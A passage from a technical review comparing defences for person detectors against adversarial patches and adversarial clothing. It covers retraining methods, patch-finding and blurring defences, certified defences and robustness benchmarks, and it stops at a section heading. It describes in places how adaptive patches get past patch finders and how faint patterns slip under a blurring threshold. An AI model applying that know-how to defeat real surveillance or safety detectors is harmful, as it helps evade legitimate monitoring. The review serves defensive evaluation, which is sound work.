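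When AdvPatches made on one PBCAT-trained detector were used against another, the target's AP50 was between 59.9 and 83.1, in each case higher than against a patch made on the target itself. Li and colleagues also ran the PBCAT-trained Faster R-CNN on four videos of people wearing AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothing, and it detected them in most frames. The clothing came from the original attack projects, so this was also a test against old attacks.

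### Drawing training patches from a wider range

Another approach keeps the ordinary square patch but tries to make the training patches more varied. In 2021, Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse, in *Defending Object Detection Networks Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, did this with a generative adversarial network, which trains two networks against each other. The generator receives random numbers and a target class, and outputs a patch meant to make the detector report an object of that class where there is none. The detector takes the place of the second network. Training alternates between improving the generator's patches and teaching the detector to ignore them:

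$$L_D=L(x,y)+L\big(A(G(z,c),x,l,t),\,y\big)$$

Here $G(z,c)$ is the patch for random input $z$ and class $c$, and $A$ pastes it onto the photograph $x$ at location $l$ with transformation $t$. The patch does not change the correct answer $y$. Unlike in fixed-patch retraining, the attack adapts to the detector as the detector learns.

Gittings and colleagues tested the trained detectors with two kinds of patch that the generator hadn't made. In A-ADS, the attacker optimises the pixels directly, while in A-DIP an auxiliary network produces them, which gives the patch quite different textures. The table shows the mAP for two of their detectors against old patches, made on the undefended model, and new patches, made on the trained one.

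| Detector | Patch | Undefended | Trained, old patches | Trained, new patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | A-ADS | 3.86 | 33.06 | 5.63 |
| | A-DIP | 4.75 | 9.71 | 5.11 |
| Mask R-CNN (ResNeXt-101) | A-ADS | 4.36 | 40.55 | 14.89 |
| | A-DIP | 7.72 | 20.39 | 17.55 |

Trained detectors scored 36.39 and 40.38 against squares of random noise, so old A-ADS patches did little or no harm beyond covering part of the picture. Old A-DIP patches remained much more effective, and new patches of either kind defeated the trained Faster R-CNN almost completely. Gittings and colleagues suspect that the generator didn't produce enough different attacks. These detectors are now dated, but the experiment is a rare test of training against false objects. As in the work on hiding attacks, training protected against some attacks much better than others.

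Lee and colleagues made their training patches for YOLOv5 with incremental patch generation (IPG), which uses random batches of photographs to vary the patches. Each of 23,453 photographs has the same chance of entering a batch, which contains about 550 of them in the standard setting. The optimiser updates the patch on one batch for 200 rounds, then resets its step size and continues updating the same patch on a new batch. A single run yields a series of patches, none of which depends heavily on one set of photographs.

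To check how varied IPG's patches were, Lee and colleagues pasted patches at the same place in identical images and plotted the detector's internal features in two dimensions. The features for IPG's patches were spread more widely than those for conventional patches. But their comparison lists 25 IPG patches and only one conventional patch, so a wider spread would hardly be surprising.

Lee and colleagues call the patches they made against the retrained YOLOv5 "unseen", but they made them with IPG, the same method that produced the training patches. The attack was new only in that it was adapted to the retrained weights, and even this small change removed nearly all the protection. PBCAT, by contrast, was tested against attacks that were adapted to its retrained weights and also came from families not used in its training.

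### Teaching the detector to ignore the patch

Some of the same researchers next tried to change what the detector learns from the patches. In *TRACE*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) assume that a patch's location, rotation and brightness create misleading correlations during training. To counter this, they use instrumental-variable regression, a statistical method that Kim, Lee and Ro (2023) had already applied to adversarially trained networks in *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network*.

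The technique estimates the effect of a treatment on an outcome when a hidden factor, the confounder, influences both. It needs an instrument, which is a variable that shifts the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment and has no connection to the confounder. In TRACE the instrument is the change that a patch causes in the backbone's features, $Z=F_{adv}-F_{clean}$. Two networks then play against each other. One, $g$, turns this change into the most harmful version it can find. The other, $h$, tries to turn that version into features with which the detector can still find the object. In simplified form, they solve

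$$\max_h\min_g\;\mathbb{E}\big[o\big(F_{clean}+h(g(Z))\big)\big]$$

where $o$ is the object's objectness score multiplied by its class probability. TRACE then works backwards from the features that $h$ has learned to produce, adjusts input images to match them, and fine-tunes the detector on those images. It uses IPG patches and 10% of the training data.

The *TRACE* supplement explains that $Z$ arises from the location, brightness and angle of the patch, which the method also treats as confounders. An instrument must be independent of the confounders, so $Z$ doesn't appear to qualify. The supplement argues that $Z$ is independent because it arises in the network's backbone and most detection errors arise later, but it includes no statistical test. Even if the causal argument fails, TRACE could still work as a form of adversarial training on features.

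Lee and colleagues compare TRACE with ImageAT, their name for ordinary fine-tuning on images with the same patches. They fine-tuned on patches rotated by up to 30 degrees, then tested every angle up to 90 degrees in either direction. Outside the trained range, detection confidence dropped sharply in several examples with ImageAT but stayed steady with TRACE. Moving the patch around the box and changing its brightness gave similar results. These tests cover changes in placement and appearance that are new to the detector but small.

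Lee and colleagues created their "unseen" attack by adding printability and smoothness penalties to the loss that produced the training patches. The resulting patches look smoother and less noisy, and they describe the two sets as having entirely different distributions. But Thys and colleagues included the same two penalties in AdvPatch in 2019, and the attack still makes a patch by optimising pixels to hide an object. *TRACE* reports better results than ImageAT on these patches, which is evidence of transfer to a closely related attack but little evidence of transfer to clothing or naturalistic patches.

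A physical trial used a webcam in a mock unmanned shop. Of the five cases shown, patches hid products from the original detector in four, from ImageAT in one and from TRACE in none. Five cases are too few to estimate a success rate.

Detectors can learn to treat an adversarial pattern as a sign of a person. *Detectors Learn the Wrong Thing* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, July 2026) provides the most direct evidence so far of this shortcut and introduces InsCAT, a training method to counter it. On inputs with adversarial texture but no person, a detector trained with a comparison method, AT-Mix, had a false-positive rate of 46.9%. InsCAT reduced it to 7.3%. During training, InsCAT pulls the features of a person in adversarial clothing towards those of the same person without it, and pushes them away from the features of the texture alone, so the detector gains nothing by relying on the texture.

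InsCAT also reached an average AP of 82.3 against eight textures on rendered street scenes, 11.1 points more than the best alternative. Huang and colleagues call the textures "independently generated", which could mean eight methods absent from training or eight separate runs of methods used in training. It is also unclear whether the attacker optimised the textures against the trained detector. The answer matters because PBCAT scored about 90 against patches made on another model and about 60 against adaptive textures. The fall in false positives is the firmer result because it doesn't depend on the answer.

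### Training without any attacks

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids overfitting to particular attacks by training only on ordinary photographs. For its defence, it uses a small network that turns random numbers into adjustments to a YOLO detector's weights, producing a slightly different detector each time. The training loss rewards accurate detection and penalises similarity between the generated detectors' weights. Each detector also transforms the input image in its own way, so a patch that fools one is less likely to fool the rest. The system runs ten of these detectors and combines their results.

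The weight adjustments are deliberately simple. For a layer with weights $\Theta$, the network outputs two narrow matrices $A$ and $B$, and the new weights are $\Theta+BA$. Wu and colleagues found that more complex adjustments improved accuracy on clean images up to a point but weakened robustness.

Wu and colleagues report that AdROD generalised better than the adversarially trained detectors in their comparison. They assume that an attacker may know everything about the system except the random numbers in use at that moment. Such an attacker can still look for a patch that works on most of the detectors the system might generate. The defence therefore depends on how much those detectors differ, rather than on which attacks its designers anticipated.

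### The cost in clean accuracy and computation

Robustness is of little use if the detector becomes worse at ordinary detection, so the scores below are for images without patches. Datasets and scoring rules differ between rows, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Training | Detector and score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBCAT | Faster R-CNN, AP50 on Inria | 96.2 | 95.4 |
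| Generated patches (Gittings and colleagues) | Faster R-CNN, mAP on COCO | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| IPG patches | YOLOv5, mAP50 on COCO | 65.8 | 65.5 |
| TRACE | YOLOv5, mAP50 on COCO | 65.8 | 53.8 |
| TRACE | YOLOv8, mAP50 on COCO | 68.1 | 58.0 |

Detectors trained with most of the methods lost less than a point. In Bayer and colleagues' tests, YOLOv10 lost at most about one point over five rounds of retraining. The change for IPG was also small, but precision fell from 74.4 to 70.9 while recall rose slightly, so the retrained YOLOv5 found a few more objects but also made more false detections.

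TRACE is the exception, losing 10 to 12 points. ImageAT did no better, scoring 53.8 on YOLOv5 and 54.0 on YOLOv8. This is puzzling because ImageAT is also conventional training on IPG patches, and what appears to be the same YOLOv5 lost almost nothing in the earlier IPG experiment. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the data may explain the difference. Either way, ImageAT seems to be a weak version of conventional retraining, so beating it is a modest achievement.

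Computing time varies even more. On eight RTX 3090 graphics cards, training with PBCAT took 44 hours for Faster R-CNN, 38 for FCOS and 48 for DN-DETR, which is 29% to 50% longer than ℓ∞ training. These times exclude adversarial training of the backbone, because Li and colleagues used one that was already trained. Using PBCAT on YOLO would require adversarially training a backbone first.

Training would take much more computation without reusing gradients. Li and colleagues calculate that the 2019 method for classifiers would need $n(t+k)$ passes through a detector for each update, where $n$ is the number of objects, $t$ the number of steps to find a patch position and $k$ the number of steps to optimise the patch. With five objects and ten steps for each purpose, it would need 100 passes, while PBCAT needs one.

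Making the patches takes most of the work in fixed-patch retraining. IPG needed 112.55 hours on one RTX 4090 to make 25 patches, or 4.5 hours each, while the usual procedure took 49.4 hours for a single patch. The IPG patches were slightly less effective, hiding 60.0% of objects compared with 66.9% for the conventional patch. At IPG's rate, the 50 patches for one round of retraining would take about 225 hours, and a defender would have to make new ones after every round to keep up with an adaptive attacker.

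PBCAT, IPG and TRACE do not slow the detector down after training, but AdROD adds computation to every frame. On a small computer for vehicles, one YOLO detector processed 66.9 frames per second, while ten generated detectors processed only 5.4. AdROD therefore has a mode that runs a single detector and switches on the other models only when a tracked object suddenly disappears. A pattern that hides an object from the first frame onwards might never activate them, because the tracker would not have started following the object.

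## Whether defences that find and remove patches avoid the problem

Some defences remove the patch from the image instead of changing the detector's weights. They find the patch, paint over it and pass the altered image to the detector. If the removal works, it doesn't matter whether the detector was trained on that pattern. But a separate component has to find the patch, and if it was trained on known patches, it may miss new ones.

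### How four patch finders work

Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, built a defence called SAC around a segmenter, a network that estimates for each pixel the probability that it belongs to a patch. They trained it in two stages. The first used 55,000 images with ready-made square patches. The second was min-max training of the segmenter itself:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,l}\Big[\lambda\,L\big(S_\theta(x),0\big)+(1-\lambda)\max_{P}L\big(S_\theta(A(P,x,l)),M\big)\Big]$$

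Here $S_\theta$ is the segmenter, $A(P,x,l)$ is the photograph $x$ with the patch $P$ at location $l$, and $M$ is the correct mask, with ones inside the patch and zeros elsewhere. The first term penalises marks on clean images. The second trains the segmenter to mark whichever patch it marks worst. The object detector doesn't appear in the formula, so one segmenter can be used with many detectors.

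Most of the improvement came from the second stage. On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, the undefended Faster R-CNN had an mAP of 14.4 under attack. Adding a segmenter trained only on ready-made patches raised this to 18.7 against patches optimised to defeat the whole system. The second stage raised it to 40.5, compared with 49.0 on clean images. Training only on ready-made patches therefore helped the segmenter little more than it helps a detector.

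SAC then fills gaps in the mask, which raised the mAP to 44.0. If the patch is a square with sides of $s$ pixels, SAC masks every $s\times s$ square that differs from the segmenter's output in at most $\gamma s^2$ pixels. For a patch of 100 × 100 pixels and a $\gamma$ of 0.3, the segmenter could get 3,000 pixels wrong and SAC would still cover the whole patch. This guarantee holds only if the segmenter's error stays within the limit, and the proof does not rule out an attack that causes a larger error.

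Liu and colleagues report that SAC also works against two attack methods absent from its training, with an mAP above 40 on COCO. But both methods optimise the pixels of a square patch freely, as the training attack does, so the result only tests resistance to attacks similar to the one used in training.

Ad-YOLO, the defence proposed in the 2021 paper *Adversarial YOLO*, adds a "patch" class to YOLOv2. It learns to find patches the same way it learns to find people. NAPGuard is a separate detector that only draws boxes around patches. Its developers designed it with naturalistic patches in mind, and its training set contains 25 types of patch.

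NutNet learns what ordinary images look like. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. NutNet splits the image into blocks and is trained to rebuild only blocks from clean images well. It treats any block it rebuilds badly as part of a patch and paints it grey. A patch isn't further from the training data just because NutNet's designers hadn't seen that attack, but NutNet may also grey out harmless objects that look unusual.

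### Eleven defences against 94 patches

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, which Zheng, Sun and colleagues presented at ICCV in 2025, compares these four defences with seven others. The team used 13 attack methods on 11 detectors to make 94 patches, and applied each to 1,000 photographs. The resulting dataset, APDE, is less varied than one might expect from 94 patches, because 33 come from variants of one method, T-SEA, and another 22 come from two variants of AdvTexture, pasted on as ordinary patches.

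The table gives the AP50 for people, averaged over the 11 detectors, for the four defences above and for PAD. PAD uses a general-purpose segmentation model to look for regions that don't fit their surroundings, and needs no training on patches. The attacker optimised the patches against the undefended detectors, so none of these attacks was adaptive.

| Defence | Trained on patches? | Clean images | Under attack, average | Under attack, lowest score |
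|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.7 | 30.7 | – |
| SAC | yes | 92.7 | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Ad-YOLO | yes | 92.7 | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| NAPGuard | yes | 92.7 | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| NutNet | no | 89.4 | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | no | 91.4 | 76.1 | 41.0 |

The three defences trained on patches barely reduce accuracy on clean images, because they rarely mistake ordinary objects for patches. NutNet had the best worst-case result, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by three points, and by more than eight with YOLOv7. PAD takes about half a minute per image, which is too slow for live video.

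Removing patches has one clear advantage over retraining on patched people: it needn't depend on what the patch is for. Zheng and colleagues also tested a patch meant to make YOLOv2 report a person in an empty scene. The AP for these false people, where lower is better, was 35.4 without a defence, 1.0 with NAPGuard, and zero with NutNet and with PAD. Ad-YOLO left it at 35.1 because it mistook the patch for a person. They tested only one such patch, so these results are weak evidence about false-object attacks in general.

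Zheng and colleagues then retrained three defences on APDE, leaving out two attacks, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, which optimise patches for clothing. Of their tests, this comes closest to measuring how well the defences resist unseen attacks. The table shows AP50 before and after retraining.

| Defence | AdvCloak, before | AdvCloak, after | AdvTshirt, before | AdvTshirt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
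| SAC | 4.17 | 71.29 | 34.27 | 64.47 |
| Ad-YOLO | 18.29 | 22.36 | 8.19 | 37.53 |
| NAPGuard | 52.21 | 73.16 | 50.21 | 70.89 |

Training on a wider range of patches helped with patches outside that range, but very unevenly. SAC gained 67 points on AdvCloak and Ad-YOLO gained four. The paper's headline improvement of 15.09 points is an average of 21 changes, which run from 2.7 to 67.1, so a defender can infer little from it about any one defence or attack. A gap between seen and unseen attacks also remained. The retrained NAPGuard scored between 85 and 87 on all five attacks that Zheng and colleagues list from its training data, but only 71 and 73 on the two they held out.

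The two held-out attacks were also a fairly weak test of how the defences handle new attacks. Together they contributed only three patches to APDE. Both optimise free pixels to hide people, much as AdvPatch does, and bend the pattern to imitate cloth. Neither covers a whole outfit, and the attacker didn't adapt the patches to the retrained defences.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from variety and how much from the number of images. APDE has 56,400 training images before the exclusions. APRICOT, an older dataset, has 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches, which aim to make a detector report objects that aren't there. After retraining on APRICOT, NAPGuard's scores on the two held-out attacks fell from 52.21 to 43.85 for AdvCloak and from 50.21 to 41.27 for AdvTshirt. So unsuitable training patches can harm a patch finder, much as retraining made YOLOv3 more vulnerable to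 UpcPatch.

*KDAT*, by Yerushalmi Levi, Grolman and colleagues, found similar damage in a separate comparison of defences for Faster R-CNN, using photographs in which several people carried patches. Four printable patches by Thys and colleagues were kept out of training. Ad-YOLO scored lower than the undefended detector on all four, for example 32.6 instead of 42.7 on the patch that targets objectness. Part of this drop is general damage, since Ad-YOLO's score on clean images also fell, from 95.1 to 75.0. SAC helped against all four printable patches but gained at most about two points on five of the six naturalistic ones.

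### Distance from familiar patches

Zheng and colleagues measured the frequencies in naturalistic patches and other adversarial patches and found little difference. Earlier work had attributed the trouble with naturalistic patches to their supposedly having less high-frequency content, the fine detail that was thought to make adversarial patterns stand out.

They did find a difference in Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by how a trained network represents them. The network turns every image into a list of numbers. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average lists for the two sets, and $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ describe how the numbers vary together, then

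$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

A low value means that the network represents the two sets similarly. For patches made against Faster R-CNN, the distances among T-SEA, AdvPatch and the AdvTexture pattern were 57 to 75, while the distances from these three to two naturalistic patches were 149 to 173. The naturalistic patches are GNAP, a dog made by the method of Hu, Kung and colleagues, and DM-NAP, a Pomeranian made with a diffusion model.

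Zheng and colleagues report an AP50 of 47.5 for NAPGuard on the AdvTexture pattern made against YOLOv2, compared with 72.9 on T-SEA and 68.4 on AdvPatch. AdvTexture doesn't look natural, so NAPGuard should have found it easily if fine detail or a natural look were what mattered. But the pattern was far from the other patches, with distances of 142 to 247, which supports the explanation that distance from other patches makes a patch harder to find.

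AP alone is a poor measure here, because naturalistic patches lower it less and so leave less for a defence to recover. Undefended detectors still scored 73.5 on GNAP, but only 36.6 on T-SEA. The overlap between the mask and the true patch, which the table gives in per cent, is more informative.

| Defence | T-SEA | GNAP | DM-NAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Ad-YOLO | 22.4 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
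| NAPGuard | 77.2 | 10.6 | 35.0 |
| NutNet | 18.1 | 38.9 | 13.0 |
| PAD | 23.9 | 25.5 | 18.6 |

SAC and Ad-YOLO missed almost all the naturalistic patches. NAPGuard was much worse at finding them than at finding T-SEA patches, although its developers built it to find naturalistic ones. NutNet and PAD, which don't learn from patches, showed no such drop in performance. This suggests that the first three defences fail because of the patches they learned from, rather than because naturalistic patches are hard to find.

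Tan and colleagues attributed the results of their retraining experiment to similarity but did not measure it. Zheng and colleagues measured distances among the test patches, but this is still too coarse to predict failures, which would require the distance from each test patch to the data on which a given defence was trained. They also compared only five attacks.

The same gap between seen and unseen patches appears in an even simpler task, telling whether an image contains a patch at all. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) used a pretrained network to extract features from each image and a traditional classifier to label the features "clean" or "patched". They trained each classifier on clean images and one patch, then tested it on that patch or on nine others.

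On the patch used in training, the best combination (the convolutional network VGG16 with a classifier called AdaBoost) was about 99% accurate. On unseen patches, AdaBoost was among the classifiers that lost the most accuracy, and the best combination was a vision transformer with a linear classifier, which reached 79.9% on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet. A defender who chose by the results on known patches would have picked the wrong system. The transformer system's accuracy on COCO ranged from 73% to 86% depending on which patch it was trained on.

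These figures probably overstate how well the method works. All ten patches come from one earlier project, which optimised them against image classifiers, and Kumar and Agarwal did not test an attacker who adapts to the alarm. An alarm also doesn't make the detector find the person it missed. It might prompt a guard to look, but at this accuracy it would often be wrong.

### When the attacker knows about the cleaning

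An attacker who knows a patch finder is in use can optimise the patch to fool both the finder and the detector. Zheng and colleagues found that such attacks can get past most of the defences they tested. Filters that look for abrupt changes between pixels, for example, fail once the attacker makes the patch smooth. Two defences held up better because they look for signals that a patch seems to depend on, such as unusually strong activity inside the network, so an attacker who suppresses those signals also weakens the attack.

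PAD also appeared robust, but a better attack might succeed. PAD's segmentation step doesn't allow gradients through, so the team could only make the patch resemble its surroundings and hope that this would evade PAD. SAC's developers reported that adapting the attack lowered mAP only from 45.0 to 44.0, but Zheng and colleagues reproduced SAC's original adaptive attack in their own setting, with patches on people, and found that it easily bypassed SAC.

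These defences do even worse against adversarial clothing. Li and colleagues found that adaptive textures broke every defence in their comparison that didn't use adversarial training. In their 2026 paper on spectral decomposition, Zhang and colleagues tested seven earlier defences on an ordinarily trained Faster R-CNN. With each defence, the detector's AP50 was 4.25 or lower against both AdvTexture and AdvCaT. The two studies share an author, Xiaolin Hu, so their results are not independent.

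Even a defence that finds patches perfectly is likely to struggle with clothing, because if the pattern covers the whole outfit, painting over it removes most of the person. Zheng and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem with ordinary patches. As patches got larger, the defences located them more accurately, but the detectors found fewer people.

### Blurring by a fixed rule

The defence that Zhang and colleagues propose, Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), doesn't learn from patches. It applies a fixed rule to the strength of detail at several scales, and blurs what it marks instead of blacking it out. The rule starts from blocks of 2 × 2 pixels. For a block with brightness values $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ in the bottom row, the horizontal, vertical and diagonal details are

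$$D^h=\tfrac12(b+d-a-c),\quad D^v=\tfrac12(c+d-a-b),\quad D^d=\tfrac12(a+d-b-c)$$

The strength is the square root of the sum of their squares. A plain block has a strength of zero. A chequered block with values of 0.8 and 0.2 has a diagonal detail of 0.6, well above ASD's threshold of 0.17. ASD averages the strength over neighbouring blocks, marks the areas above the threshold, and repeats the calculation at coarser scales, where the thresholds are higher. Because the right scale depends on a person's distance from the camera, ASD runs the detector on four versions of the image, from no blurring to blurring at three scales, and merges the boxes.

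An attacker can stay below the threshold by using faint patterns. When the attacker kept all brightness values within a range of 0.17, Faster R-CNN with ASD fell to 58.8 on AdvPatch. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined ASD with a detector trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, which are faint by definition. The table gives the AP50 of Faster R-CNN under adaptive attack.

| Training and cleaning | AdvPatch | AdvTshirt | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
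|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, none | 37.0 | 8.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary, SAC | 57.7 | 35.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary, NAPGuard | 47.0 | 10.9 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary, ASD | 58.8 | 60.2 | 15.9 | 4.7 |
| ℓ∞, none | 55.5 | 9.6 | 29.1 | 39.6 |
| ℓ∞, SAC | 55.5 | 9.0 | 26.1 | 41.0 |
| ℓ∞, NAPGuard | 82.1 | 36.8 | 27.6 | 41.3 |
| ℓ∞, ASD | 88.0 | 62.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 |

Neither half of the combination does well against clothing on its own, but together they score about as well as PBCAT, which reached 60.2 and 56.4 on the same two textures without cleaning the images. NAPGuard helped the ℓ∞-trained detector a lot against AdvPatch but hardly at all against clothing, as expected given that it was trained to find patches. The combination barely reduced accuracy on clean images, where Faster R-CNN kept an AP50 of 96.1.

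Zhang and colleagues report tuning ASD's threshold and number of scales only on AdvPatch, so these settings look less tailored to the test than PBCAT's. But the idea for ASD came from measurements of AdvPatch and AdvTexture, so AdvCaT is a fairer test of how it handles an unfamiliar attack. The gain on AdvCaT, from 39.6 to 54.6, was much smaller than the gain on AdvTexture.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a pattern with weak detail must be a small change to the image, so ℓ∞ training covers whatever ASD misses. But they prove only the converse, that a small change has weak detail. A plain grey rectangle has no detail, yet it can change a pixel by half the brightness range. The case for combining ASD with ℓ∞ training therefore depends on the experiments, and on whether the three adaptive attacks they tried were strong enough.

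Results also varied between detectors. With FCOS, the combination scored 66.6 on AdvTexture but only 31.8 on AdvCaT. For YOLOv8, the team replaced the usual backbone before ℓ∞ training, and the resulting detector had a clean AP50 of only 66. The 10.15-point lead that the paper claims over earlier defences on YOLOv8 is its lead over ℓ∞ training alone. An older smoothing filter, LGS, combined with the same training came within 4.67 points on average and beat ASD on AdvCaT, 60.4 to 53.1. The full version of ASD also makes Faster R-CNN two and a half times slower.

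### What certified defences guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed, even one that nobody has invented yet. The two certified defences in the benchmark, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, offer different guarantees.

DetectorGuard raises an alarm instead of removing the patch. It does so when it finds signs of an object that the detector's boxes don't cover. For objects to which the proof applies, a patch can't prevent detection without setting off the alarm. This protects against a silent failure but doesn't tell the system where the hidden object is.

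ObjectSeeker runs the detector on many copies of the image, each with the area on one side of a straight line blacked out, and combines the results. Zheng and colleagues used 30 lines. If someone carries a small patch on the chest, some copies hide the patch but still show part of the person, and the patch can't affect the detector's output on those copies. If the detector finds the person in at least one copy without the patch for every position the patch could take, this proves that no pattern in a patch of that size can hide the person. The proof applies to one object in one photograph at a time, so it may cover some people in a dataset and not others.

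The defender has to state the size and number of patches in advance, because the guarantee holds only if some copy of the image hides every adversarial pixel and still shows enough of the person. A larger patch leaves less of the person visible in such a copy. If two patches are on opposite sides of the body, there may be no such copy, because a single straight cut can't remove both and keep what lies between them. Extra cuts can extend the guarantee to more patches, but Zheng and colleagues note that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of patches. In practice, the guarantee doesn't cover a texture over the whole outfit, because a copy that hides the clothes shows little more than a head and hands.

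Even within its limits, a guarantee doesn't ensure a high score. Against a single T-SEA patch on YOLOv3, the certified defences ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard had AP50 scores of 69.2 and 68.5, while NutNet and NAPGuard, which have no guarantee, both had 87.4. The benchmark gives no scores for the certified defences with three patches. When several people carried patches in tests by Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, ObjectSeeker's score was within about four points of the undefended Faster R-CNN's on nine of ten patches. ObjectSeeker also took four seconds per image, compared with 43 milliseconds for the detector alone.

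## How to measure robustness against attack families left out of training

A certificate covers only attacks within its stated limits. Defenders have to rely on tests for other attacks, such as adversarial clothing or a pattern that nobody has made yet, and most published tests use attacks that the designers of the defence already knew. Researchers have had a stricter kind of test for image classifiers since 2019, and much of it also applies to object detectors.

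### A benchmark of attacks that defenders may not use

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark called ImageNet-UA. Its latest version, from 2023, comes with 19 attacks. Each is a function $A$ that takes an image $x$ and a list of adjustable numbers $\delta$ and returns an altered image. In the Snow attack, the numbers set the brightness of individual snowflakes. In Wood they shape rings like the grain of a plank, in Elastic they bend the image, and in JPEG they change its compressed form. The attacker may use any image in the set

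$$S_x^{A,\varepsilon}=\{A(x,\delta):\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\}$$

and searches it with gradient steps, as in min-max training. The limit $\varepsilon$ applies to the adjustable numbers, not to the pixels, so an image can change far more than an ℓ∞ perturbation allows. Kaufmann and colleagues ran a study with people to check that the images keep their meaning at the strength used for the main score.

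Eight attacks count towards the score, and designers may tune their defences on the other eleven. Defenders must not use the eight, and they must let the attacker compute gradients through the defended model. The score, unforeseen adversarial accuracy (UA2), is a plain average:

$$\mathrm{UA2}=\frac{1}{|\mathbf{A}|}\sum_{A\in\mathbf{A}}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f)$$

Here $\mathbf{A}$ is the set of eight attacks, and $\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f)$ is the percentage of images that the classifier $f$ classifies correctly under attack $A$ at strength $\varepsilon_A$. The table shows the results for six older classifiers. The last column gives the accuracy under whichever attack lowered it most.

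| Classifier and training | No attack | ℓ∞ attack | UA2 | Lowest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt-base, ℓ∞ | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 | 2.5 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, ordinary | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.2 |

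Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack is a narrow measure of robustness. ConvNeXt-V2-large got every image wrong under that attack, yet its UA2 is almost twice that of the ResNet-50 trained to resist it. The ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 is more accurate than the ℓ2-trained one under the ℓ∞ attack but has a lower UA2. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore recommend ℓ2 training as the baseline that new methods should beat.

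That recommendation looks weaker when the attacks are scored individually, because the ℓ2-trained network's whole lead comes from JPEG. It scored 39.7 on that attack, while the ℓ∞-trained network scored 6.9. Over the other seven attacks, the ℓ2-trained network averaged 10.2 and the ℓ∞-trained network averaged 10.4.

DINOv2, the best classifier in the table, had no adversarial training. Its results come from pretraining on a very large set of images. An adversarially trained detector may also do well on new attacks because of its backbone, so evaluations should report its score alongside that of a detector with the same backbone and ordinary training.

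Results on the benchmark also support the idea that training can improve resistance to attacks it didn't include. On a CIFAR-10 version, adding PixMix, a form of image mixing, to ℓ∞ training raised UA2 from 37.3 to 45.1. On a 100-class version of ImageNet-UA, adding the variation penalty of Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal to another adversarial training method raised UA2 from 26.2 to 29.5.

The size of a third gain depends on the baseline. The noise-generating method from *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* reached 51.1 on the CIFAR-10 version, and Kaufmann and colleagues compare this with 21.4 for the best network trained on one ℓp perturbation. But elsewhere in their paper, such networks score 41.5 and 45.8 on what seems to be the same test, so the real gain may be closer to 5 points than to 30.

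### What has to change for detectors

In ImageNet-UA, the attacker computes a new change for every image. For one attack, the benchmark estimates

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\delta}\mathbf{1}\{f(A(x,\delta))=y\}\Big]$$

where the term in braces counts 1 if the classifier is right and 0 otherwise. Someone in a printed shirt has to choose the pattern before the camera takes the picture. For a family of printed patterns, the test should therefore look for

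$$\min_{P}\;\mathrm{AP}\big(f,\{A(P,x,t)\}_x\big)$$

with the minimum over the pattern $P$ outside the score for the whole set of photographs. This attacker is weaker, because using one pattern throughout is only one of the options open to an attacker who can make a new pattern for each photograph. A good result against printed patterns is therefore no evidence about patches computed separately for each photograph, such as PGDPatch.

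For printed patterns, the strength limit must also be redefined as a list of allowed sizes, positions, numbers of copies and colours. This list must be the same for the hardened and undefended detectors. As a control, the test needs a plain grey square the same size as the pattern, as in Bayer and colleagues' work on YOLOv10.

Attacks that make a detector report a false object need a separate measure, because there is no person whose box could vanish. Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) offer a workable one in *APRICOT*. They count an attack as successful if the detector reports an object with a confidence above 0.3 whose box overlaps the patch's box by at least 0.1 and is at most twice as large. The size limit helps exclude detections of larger real objects behind the patch, such as a bench. In their tests, detectors often labelled square patches "kite" and round ones "doughnut",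 whatever object the attacker had intended. A blank square or disc might get the same labels, so a test should include both for comparison.

Printing the patches also changes the results. Braunegg and colleagues first pasted their patches into photographs digitally, and Faster R-CNN detected a false object at 77% of them. The rate was 38% for printed patches that volunteers photographed in public places. It fell from 65% to 17% for SSD and from 76% to 31% for RetinaNet, two other detectors from that period. Part of the drop must come from size, because the digital patches took up 5% to 25% of the image and the photographed ones about 2%. A test would have to keep the size the same to isolate the effect of printing.

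Digital tests don't always rank defences correctly. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* includes a physical test with 30 printed patches at several distances, angles and light levels. PAD, one of the best defences on digital images, fell behind many others in the physical test because it often misidentified the person as a patch.

### A protocol that leaves out one family at a time

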